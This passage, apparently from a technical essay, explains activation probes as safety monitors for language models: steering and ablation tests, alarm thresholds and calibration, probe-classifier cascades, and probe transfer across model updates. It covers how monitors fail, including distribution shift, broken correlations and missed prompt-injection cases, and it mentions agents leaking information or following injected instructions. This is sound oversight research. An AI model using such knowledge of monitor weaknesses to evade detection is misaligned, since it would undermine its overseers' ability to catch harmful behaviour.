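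Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o generally needed the fewest labelled examples to reach a given AUROC. They also trained probes for harassment and violence on English text or on one conversation form, then tested them on the other languages or the other form. When probes performed equally well on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary last-token probes on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary ones in two. The test sets had only 522 passages before these splits, and the researchers report AUROC rather than detection at a low false-positive rate.

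The model's own yes-or-no answer detected harassment and violence well. With enough training data, probes did better, especially at detecting false answers to obscure factual questions. Combining the probe's score with the model's answer barely improved on the better of the two.

Prompted probing loses much of a probe's computational savings because the model has to process the conversation again in a new format. Putting the question at the end limits the extra computation. For a 1,000-token passage and ten 40-token questions, the model can process the passage once and then each question separately, for a total of 1,400 tokens. If each question came first, it would have to process the passage ten times, for a total of 10,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when the extra computation is feasible. They did not compare it with a model fine-tuned for monitoring, but they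 mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best results.

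## Testing whether the model uses the direction

Tests on unfamiliar data measure how well a probe predicts a property, but not whether the model uses the probe's direction to produce its behaviour. To test that, researchers change the activations along the direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes. These changes often have little effect on a behaviour, even when the direction detects it almost perfectly.

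### Detecting, steering and ablating

Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. It has three uses:

| Use | Formula | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | s = w·h + b | The score separates cases with and without the behaviour |
| Steering | h′ = h − αw | The behaviour becomes rarer as α grows |
| Ablation | h′ = h − (w·h)w | The behaviour becomes rarer |

If w = (0.8, 0.6), b = 0 and h = (3, 4), the score is 4.8. Steering by subtracting αw with α = 2 moves the activation to (1.4, 2.8) and lowers the score to 2.8. It also lowers every other activation's score by 2, so the differences between inputs remain. Adding αw instead steers towards the behaviour. Ablation moves the activation to (−0.84, 1.12) and lowers the score to 0. Every input then has the same score, so later parts of the model cannot distinguish inputs by their position along w.

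### Why steering is weak evidence

A large enough steering push can change a model's behaviour even along a direction the model hardly uses, so successful steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its activation has a component above 2 along some direction u, and the probe's direction w has a cosine of 0.2 with u. A harmful request produces a component of 4 along u. Steering against w with α = 12 lowers this by 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, to 1.6, and the model complies. But if the activation's ordinary component along w is only 1, ablating w lowers the component along u by only 0.2, to 3.8, and the model still refuses.

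The result also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured both whether the model judged a given conversation to be high-stakes and how high-stakes its own new replies were. On real conversations, their strongest push along the mean difference moved the model's judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low and high stakes, but a language model's rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Detection worked best at layer 20, while steering changed the model's judgement most at layers 6 to 10.

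Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the two groups' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and make up more answers. For output format, by contrast, one direction both detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code-block markers and, when added, removed the markers on every query.

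The angle between the detecting and steering directions doesn't reliably predict such results, because a detector fitted to the format activations was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format. Class separation is a somewhat better guide. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports more reliable steering where the classes were further apart along the mean difference. This is only a tendency, and the Norlandia case is an exception.

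### Detection without correction

Both successful and failed steering are weak evidence about whether a model uses a direction. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added it at one layer just before the answer began, at three positive and three negative strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answer.

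The probe's error detection was modest, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, the model's confidence in its output predicted errors better than the probe did, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the probe can give a warning before the model has written anything.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed steering: the direction may accompany wrong answers without causing them, or a single push at one layer and position may be too crude. It seems at least as likely that the models lacked the facts they needed. A model that has never learned who won a particular tennis match can't recover the name from a general push towards correctness. At best it could answer "I don't know", which the test would count as a failure. It is also odd that steering corrected exactly zero answers even when the models chose their words partly at random, since chance alone should have corrected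 a few. The result needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

### The necessity check

Ablation tests necessity more directly. In April 2026, an independent researcher ran all three tests on directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 in most cases, and steering reduced the behaviour in every case. Ablation was less consistent:

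| Model and behaviour | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Mistral's mean-difference direction had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, so it didn't work as a detector. The sycophancy failures in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 are more interesting because the direction detected and steered the behaviour, but removing the direction didn't reduce it.

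The researcher's explanation is that the mean difference mixes the direction the model uses with a confound such as formality or sentence length. Partial whitening, which first removes the largest component of variation within the classes, should reduce the confound. In Gemma-2, ablating the partly whitened direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Suppose harmful requests raise the coordinate the model uses by 1 and a style coordinate by 3, so the mean difference is (1, 3). Ablating this direction turns a typical harmful activation, (1, 3), into (0, 0), which also removes the signal the model uses. Only a harmful request without the usual style, (1, 0), keeps most of that signal, at (0.9, −0.3). The behaviour therefore survives ablation because of the confound mainly on prompts, or at token positions, where the style doesn't appear in its usual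 proportion.

The researcher turned these results into a procedure to repeat whenever the model changes:

1. On labelled examples, compute the plain mean difference and the partly whitened version, then the cosine between them.
2. If the cosine is at least 0.80, choose the plain version. Otherwise choose the whitened one.
3. Ablate the chosen direction at every token and measure how often the behaviour occurs, with a 95% confidence interval for the change.
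4. Accept the direction if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

The interval matters because these tests often use few prompts. If refusals fell from 80 to 63 out of 100, the interval used here (Newcombe's, for a difference between two proportions) would run from a fall of 4 points to a fall of 29. If they rose from 80 to 83, it would run from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 14, so the test could not distinguish the rise from no change.

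The procedure found a working direction in all 17 cases that had one and raised an alarm in the other five. But the researcher chose the 0.80 cut-off using these same 22 cases. Any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same results, which suggests that they don't depend on a finely tuned cut-off. This doesn't show that the cut-off will work for new models or behaviours. An alarm means only that the chosen direction failed, since the procedure doesn't search for others.

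### How ablation can mislead

Ablating the direction may have no effect even when the model depends on the information. Later layers may restore what the ablation removed, using earlier tokens or other directions. The same layer may also hold a second copy of the information, as in Jiang's refitting experiments. Refitting the probe at the ablated layer and at later layers is a way to check for both, and it takes little compute.

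Jiang's stronger test fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a fixed limit. It then removes all the collected directions from the running model and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In small models trained on two tasks (tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and combining permutations), removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the full set eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%.

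The comparison with random removals is essential. On a third task, the procedure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing that many at random already reduced performance by 31% to 64%. In larger pretrained models, the procedure usually reached its limit before it had removed all the information.

Standardising can also produce a false null. If an engineer fits a probe on standardised activations, converting its weights back to the original coordinates means dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, so coordinates that barely vary can dominate the direction. Ablating that direction then removes almost nothing from the activations. Jiang treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable if the activations' average squared component along the direction is less than three times their average along a random direction.

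The opposite error is to conclude that the model needs a direction when ablating it has only damaged the model. Ablation sets the component along w to zero, which may be far from its normal values. If the component is 20 for harmless prompts and 26 for harmful ones, setting it to zero produces activations unlike those the model usually processes. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablating a refusal direction made one model produce nonsense. A script that only counts refusals would record this as a success. Setting the component to its average, as in the earlier formula for removing PC1, is safer.

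The engineer should still read some outputs and check performance on unrelated tasks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* warns that removal guided by a probe can leave a concept partly intact and, in the worst case, destroy the features the task needs.

### Readable directions and used directions

Date arithmetic is the most extreme example of a direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to use. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. A linear probe on an early layer explained 98% of the variation in the date's position in the year. Ablating the probe's subspace (the few directions it reads) lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as ablating random directions. Ablating a different four-dimensional subspace at the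 same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

The two subspaces were 88 degrees apart, almost exactly the angle expected between random subspaces of that size. The contrast between them also appeared in three other models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Fadnavis and colleagues fitted the probe to read dates but searched for the other subspace by its effect on the answers. The damage was still fairly specific to date questions, where the fall was 12.6 times the average fall on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, so the search probably didn't just find directions that break the model. The model doesn't need the probe's particular subspace, but it may still need the dates, which other directions may also carry.

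In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a probe reads from what the model uses at the level of individual features. They replaced part of Gemma 2 2B's computation with features that are easier to trace, then identified which ones contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the score cut it from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the token changed the token every time and left the score at 102.

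The clean separation that Palit and colleagues describe results partly from their leaving out the features the two sets shared. Removing those shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. The two sets overlapped even more for truthfulness, and removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score changed 25% of tokens.

Some probes find directions that matter to the task. *H-Probes* (2026) reports that ablating the subspace a probe had found for the structure of a reasoning problem hurt accuracy on school mathematics more than ablating a random subspace of the same size. Whether a model uses a probe's direction therefore has to be tested for each probe and model.

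### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

A monitor only has to predict, so it can be useful even if changing the direction it reads doesn't change the model's behaviour. A barometer, similarly, can warn of a storm without causing it. Many monitored properties aren't behaviours of the model. A high-stakes probe, for example, measures a property of the user's situation, which the model may represent accurately without changing its reply. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue in neutral language, but an operator may still want to know that the message is there.

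However, correlations can break. A barometer also falls when it is carried up a mountain, even if no storm is coming. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that their result undermines the use of probes as safety monitors, because a probe could keep detecting a direction that the model has stopped using. That is a real danger for a probe meant to predict what the model is about to do. It matters less for one that detects facts about the input, such as the date probe, which identified the dates correctly.

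The best evidence that features the model uses predict its behavior better comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. To find the features it uses, they copied parts of its activations from one prompt into another and looked for parts that changed the answer as the task's logic implies. They then trained the same kind of linear probe on these features and on the activations at the last prompt token. The table gives AUROCs for three tasks: checking whether a price lies in a range, completing a sentence with the right name, and recalling facts.

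| Task and change | Last token, familiar | Used features, familiar | Last token, changed | Used features, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Price range, typos | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Names, another language | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Names, reworded | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Facts, another language | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
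| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.917 |

The price and fact tasks provide the most persuasive evidence. The two probes performed equally well on familiar prompts, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer either. But the probe on features the model uses did better after every change. Its average AUROC across the six changed tests was 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the last-token probe.

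Another method did better still, but it requires running the model several more times for each case. It takes the features the model uses on a new prompt, inserts them into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly, and checks whether the output changes as it should. It ranked first in eight of ten changed tests and raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

These results support the case for causal evidence but don't settle it. The features the model uses are often at tokens other than the last, so part of the gain may come from reading a better position. On multiple-choice questions and a fifth task about following instructions, the two probes performed almost equally well, perhaps because the last token already carried the features the model used. On the reworded name task, a probe on features outside the known mechanism scored 0.749 and beat both probes in the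 table. Some early-layer features strongly affected answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. The method also requires at least a partial understanding of how the model does the task, which nobody has for "harmful intent".

Causal evidence is optional for a probe that flags risky inputs and passes them to a stronger monitor. Labelled examples from the real traffic more directly measure what the operator needs, and an ablation test can't replace them. The test can still help the operator choose between two probes that perform equally well, especially if the traffic is likely to change and there are few labelled examples of the new traffic.

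Causal evidence is needed when someone wants to act on the direction or use it to explain the model's behaviour. Before developers build a system that steers the model in response to an alarm, they need to show that steering along this direction at this layer improves the replies without making them incoherent. To conclude that a model refused because of what the probe detected, an investigator needs an ablation with random controls and a refitted probe. A developer who wants to know whether retraining made a model more honest has to test its behaviour directly, because the deception score can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

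## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor needs a threshold to raise an alarm. Whether the alarm is usable depends on the false positive rate and detection rate at that threshold, and on how rare harmful requests are, none of which AUROC measures.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A probe that detects 80% of harmful requests at a 1% FPR flags

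100 × 0.80 = 80 harmful requests

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 harmless requests

Only one alarm in 126 is correct. At five minutes per alarm, each day's alarms take 840 hours to review. Yet the probe is good by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 0.987 if its scores form two bell curves of equal width.

In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the FPR, the share of alarms that are correct is

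πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, raising D hardly helps. Even if a probe caught all 100 harmful requests at the same FPR, only one in 101 of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% while keeping detection at 80% would leave 80 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Results on test collections look much better because harmful requests make up a larger share of them. If a tenth of the requests were harmful, 90% of the original probe's alarms would be correct.

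A team can therefore start from the number of alarms it can handle. If reviewers can read 500 a day, the FPR has to be about 0.05% or lower, and the useful measure is how many harmful requests the probe catches at that FPR. AUROC doesn't show this. For instance, two of Llorente-Saguer's methods had nearly the same AUROC but clearly different detection rates at 1% FPR.

AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, optimizing how it ranked cases only where the false-alarm rate was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, detection rose from 78% to 81% and actual false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. In a version aimed at 5%, detection fell from 72% to 57%. Gao had also seen the test results by then, so the experiment illustrates the mismatch but doesn't establish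 that this training method is better.

### What counts as one false alarm

A monitor may check a conversation many times, once per token, message or tool call. If each check of a harmless conversation has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. If the checks aren't independent, the chance after ten can range from 5%, when false alarms always occur on all ten checks together, to 50%, when no conversation has more than one. The false alarm rate per check therefore doesn't determine how many conversations the monitor will interrupt.

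*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that someone tries to recruit into leaking information. In episodes where the agent never leaked, one detector raised false alarms on 4.8% of model calls, but 61% of those episodes had at least one. The 51 episodes contained 1,407 calls, or about 28 each. Independent alarms would have hit about 74% of episodes, so the clustering of alarms in the same episodes lowered the share only a little.

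The remedy is to calibrate the threshold on the unit the operator will act on, such as a message, a conversation or a whole task. If that unit is a conversation, the operator takes the highest score from each harmless conversation and sets the threshold using these maxima. The checks within a conversation then don't need to be independent.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless coding sessions, because a single false alarm can interrupt an entire session. Its probe is a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token. On test data, the probe flagged 0.80% of the passages in harmless sessions but 5.44% of the sessions.

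Detection rates also depend on the unit. The same probe flagged 94% of harmful sessions at some point, but in 28% of harmful sessions the first alarm came only after the first harmful passage, so a system using it could have stopped the harm as it began in at most 66%. The unit also affects which training labels work best. Probes trained with one label per session were slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at locating the harmful passage, which an operator needs to do to block one reply and let the rest of the session continue.

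### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A threshold that flags 5% of the harmless calibration cases can have a true FPR above 5%. By chance, some calibration sets contain too few high-scoring harmless cases, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, with about 500 harmless cases each time. The true FPR was above 5% in roughly half of the runs, and cross-validation did no better.

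To limit this risk, an engineer can set the threshold at the highest harmless score in the calibration set and raise an alarm only above it. Suppose there are m independent harmless cases and the limit on the FPR is α. Consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if every one of the m calibration cases falls below that score, which has probability

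(1 − α)ᵐ

For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most δ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 5%, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the calibration set needs at least 59 harmless cases. For small α, the formula is approximately 3/α.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, under which the FPR stays within the limit only on average over possible calibration sets. Their formula for average control requires at least 1/α − 1 cases:

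| FPR limit | Smallest set, 95% confidence | Smallest set, average control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

The weaker guarantee requires fewer calibration cases, but an operator usually calibrates once and then keeps the resulting threshold. With 19 cases and the threshold set at the highest score, the true false positive rate exceeds 5% in 38% of calibration sets.

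Thresholds set with these minimum sizes tend to be stricter than necessary. If the threshold is the highest of 59 harmless scores, its true FPR averages 1/60, or 1.7%, so the probe detects less than it would at the 5% limit. If the scores form two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.95, detection is 75% at 5% FPR and 58% at 1.7%.

With more cases, the threshold can move down to the r-th highest score. It is then too low only if fewer than r of the m cases fall in the top share α, so the condition becomes

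Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. For a 5% limit, the second-highest score needs 93 cases. With 372 cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest, which leaves 11 calibration cases (3.0%) above the threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on mathematical answers and harmful conversations, using scores from external models instead of probes. They counted a safe reply or conversation as a false alarm if any step crossed the threshold. False alarms stayed within the limits, and one fixed threshold worked about as well as more complex sequential tests and usually raised the alarm sooner. But calibration can't improve a weak score, and detection fell when they scored Mistral-7B's mathematical answers with the model's own token probabilities instead of an external model. At a false alarm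 rate of about 30%, the detection rate dropped from over 90% to around 50%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The formula assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same harmless traffic the monitor will see. Ten conversations from one customer, or ten attempts at one task, may provide little more information than a single case. The formula also assumes that the probe was final before calibration started and that no calibration case was used to train it or choose its layer. Tied scores don't invalidate the formula as long as the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, but they can leave some of the allowed false alarms unused. In the cyber-misuse study, a language model that gave whole-number scores flagged only 23 of 3,846 harmless validation sessions at a 1% limit, while the probe could flag 38.

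The most serious problem is a mismatch between the calibration data and real traffic, which a larger sample doesn't solve. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set its thresholds using 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That sample was over 30 times the minimum size for a 1% limit, yet the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages in LMSYS, a similar collection. Keeping the rate on LMSYS at 1% required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. In the example with a million requests, such a mismatch would increase false alarms from 9,999 to between 20,000 and 36,000.

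The guarantee also covers only the average over all harmless traffic. The cyber probe's threshold for 5% of harmless sessions produced very different rates by source:

| Source of harmless sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions from an outside collection | 0.6% |
| The developers' simulated sessions | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Data from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Data from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.3% |

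The last figure has a standard error of 8.6 points, but the differences between the larger groups are clearly real. If one group of customers is especially important, it needs its own calibration set of at least the minimum size. A new version of the monitored model can also shift the scores, so the guarantee applies only to the version that produced the calibration scores.

### Gao's four tests

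Gao applied these rules to four tasks, fixing each threshold before checking its performance on the test data. The high-stakes task uses McKenzie and colleagues' messages. In the refusal task, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will decline a request. In the third task, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result containing an injected instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow it. In the fourth, a browser agent works in customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail the task.

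The table gives results for monitors that combine activations with a baseline built from the visible text:

| Task | Harmless calibration cases | False alarms, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
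| Browser task failure | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes messages and refusals, false alarms stayed within both the 5% and 10% limits. Activations substantially improved detection over text-only baselines at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit the gain was smaller, at 8 percentage points for high-stakes messages (95% interval −2 to 22) and 4 for refusals (1 to 7). Of the 969 requests in the refusal test, 207 also appeared in the training set, which could have inflated the result. On the other 762 requests, activations still added 8 points at the 5% limit and 3 at the 10% limit.

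The agent results were much worse. A secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC on this task, 0.922, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction, and at 10% it detected four. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught more cases without exceeding the false-alarm limit, but nobody could have known that from the calibration data.

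The 0.922 AUROC and the detection rate differ partly because they use different units. The AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks individual attempts, while the detection rate is calculated over cases, each with up to ten attempts. Gao counts a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case sets off the monitor, and a detection if any unsafe attempt does. For the main monitors, the AUROC by case was only about 0.80.

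The main monitors instead raised too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% with activations alone and 20.0% with activations and text combined. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which probably explains the mismatch. The text baseline also reached 20.0%, so the failure isn't specific to activations. At the 5% limit, the baseline's two false alarms and all the main monitors' detections came from tasks involving Slack, the workplace chat program. The baseline's false alarm rate was 14% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

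This test shows that a high AUROC and a correctly calculated threshold together don't guarantee a working alarm. It is too small to show that activation monitors fail for agents in general. It had 38 positive cases, and Gao had required 40 in advance. When Gao recalibrated on one attempt per case, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

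The browser agent's monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 in a test with 2,237 scored actions, but those actions came from a few repeated types of task. Gao set no alarm threshold because a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 independent types of harmless task, and the calibration set had only 23. Reporting zero false alarms would have been less honest, because the monitor could never have raised an alarm.

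### Three levels of claim

Gao distinguishes three claims that researchers can make about a monitor, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. **The property is readable.** A probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well.
2. **Activations add predictive value.** The probe improves on a strong baseline that sees the same information at the same moment, and the confidence interval for the gain, based on whole cases, lies above zero.
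3. **The alarm policy is valid.** The developer has defined the unit of alarm and the cost of mistakes and fixed the threshold on separate data. On a test with enough positive cases, false alarms stay within the limit and detection is high enough to be useful.

By these rules, the high-stakes and refusal monitors added predictive value, while both agent monitors showed only that the property could be read from the activations. None of the monitors had a valid alarm policy.

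For the high-stakes and refusal monitors, that verdict depends partly on rules Gao chose. Those rules required at least 80% detection at both limits and a minimum test size set in advance. These two tests were done on older benchmarks and had no preset minimum size. Gao acknowledges that 80% isn't a universal standard. An operator who wants a first filter could reasonably accept a monitor that keeps its false alarms within the limit and catches 64% or 72% of cases. The agent monitors have a more basic problem, since their calibration either didn't carry over to the test or couldn't be done.

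### Cascades

A cascade reduces false alarms by having a monitor that uses little compute pass suspicious cases to a more accurate one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues' pairing of a probe with Gemini is one example. They trace the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose early stage rejected most of the picture with little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed linear probes as the first stage for monitoring language models. They found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

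The threshold can allow many more false alarms when the probe is part of a cascade than when it blocks replies itself. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a harmless request that the probe flags goes to a stronger classifier, and the user sees a refusal only if the final decision is to block it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the final score is

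0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table compares it with earlier designs:

| Design | Computation | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
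| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final design needs about an eighth of the computation of the cascade without a probe, and about a fortieth of that of the single classifier. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier processed all traffic and accounted for 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no computation, reduces the total from 27.8 to 6.4. Passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of roughly 10% reduces it further, to 3.5.

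The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate measured for its original system, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of queries. The probe mainly saves computation, and the cascade without it refused fewer queries than the one with it.

The probe also seems to make different mistakes from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and classifier together also detected more than either did alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so its false alarms may disproportionately affect scientists. The researchers measured detection by having people try to defeat the system, so there is no detection rate for ordinary harmful requests to compare with the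 0.05%.

AI companies now build longer cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### The million requests, continued

In the earlier example, the probe sends 80 harmful and 9,999 harmless requests to the second classifier. Suppose that classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and would flag 0.1% of all harmless requests if it read every one. The cascade then catches 72 harmful requests. If the two monitors' false alarms are independent, it also flags about ten harmless ones.

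The probe's and the classifier's false positives are unlikely to be independent, because the probe forwards the harmless requests that look suspicious. In the worst case, all 1,000 requests that the classifier would wrongly flag are among the 9,999 that the probe forwards. The share of correct alarms could therefore be anywhere between 7% and 88%. To narrow this range, the team has to measure the classifier's FPR on requests the probe has flagged.

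The second classifier also can't recover the 20 harmful requests the probe missed, so it makes sense to lower the probe's threshold. Suppose that at a 5.5% FPR, close to the share of traffic Anthropic's probe passes on, the probe catches 95 of the 100:

| | Probe alone, 1% FPR | Cascade, probe at 1% | Cascade, probe at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the classifier reads | 0 | 10,079 | about 55,090 |
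| Harmful requests caught | 80 | 72 | about 86 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 10 to 1,000 | 55 to 1,000 |

The cascade with the lower threshold catches more harmful requests than the probe alone and raises at most a tenth as many false alarms, but the compute-intensive classifier has to process about one request in 18.

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes, even with perfect detection. If 0.05% of harmless queries were refused, independently of one another, someone who sent 1,000 of them a month would have a 39% chance of at least one false refusal that month.

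A cascade needs its own calibration, based on its final decision. To certify a limit of 0.05% with 95% confidence, a team needs at least 5,990 independent harmless conversations that have gone through both stages. Ordinary traffic can supply them, because almost all of it is harmless. But at this base rate, a sample of that size has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful conversation, which would probably get one of the highest scores and push the threshold up. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

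## Keeping the monitor valid when the model changes

Developers often keep the same probe and threshold after they fine-tune, compress or replace a model, even though the activations have changed. Harmful cases usually still score above harmless ones, so an AUROC check after the update can give a good result even when the false-positive rate (FPR) at the old threshold has changed a lot.

### How an update changes the scores

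If an update changes the activation for some text from h to h + Δ, the probe's score changes by w·Δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. Only the component of Δ along w affects the score.

If w·Δ is about the same for every text, all scores shift by about the same amount, so their order stays the same but the threshold is now in the wrong place. If the direction that separates the classes rotates by an angle θ, the old probe captures only about cos θ of the separation. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of it, which lowers the AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.967 for classes three standard deviations apart. A rotation of 73°, which Llorente-Saguer measured between the base and chat models of Gemma-3, would leave 29%.

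In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. The safety direction had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the class separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the cosines of the rotation angles. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so an angle alone is not a good reason to discard a probe.

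### Which updates damage the ranking

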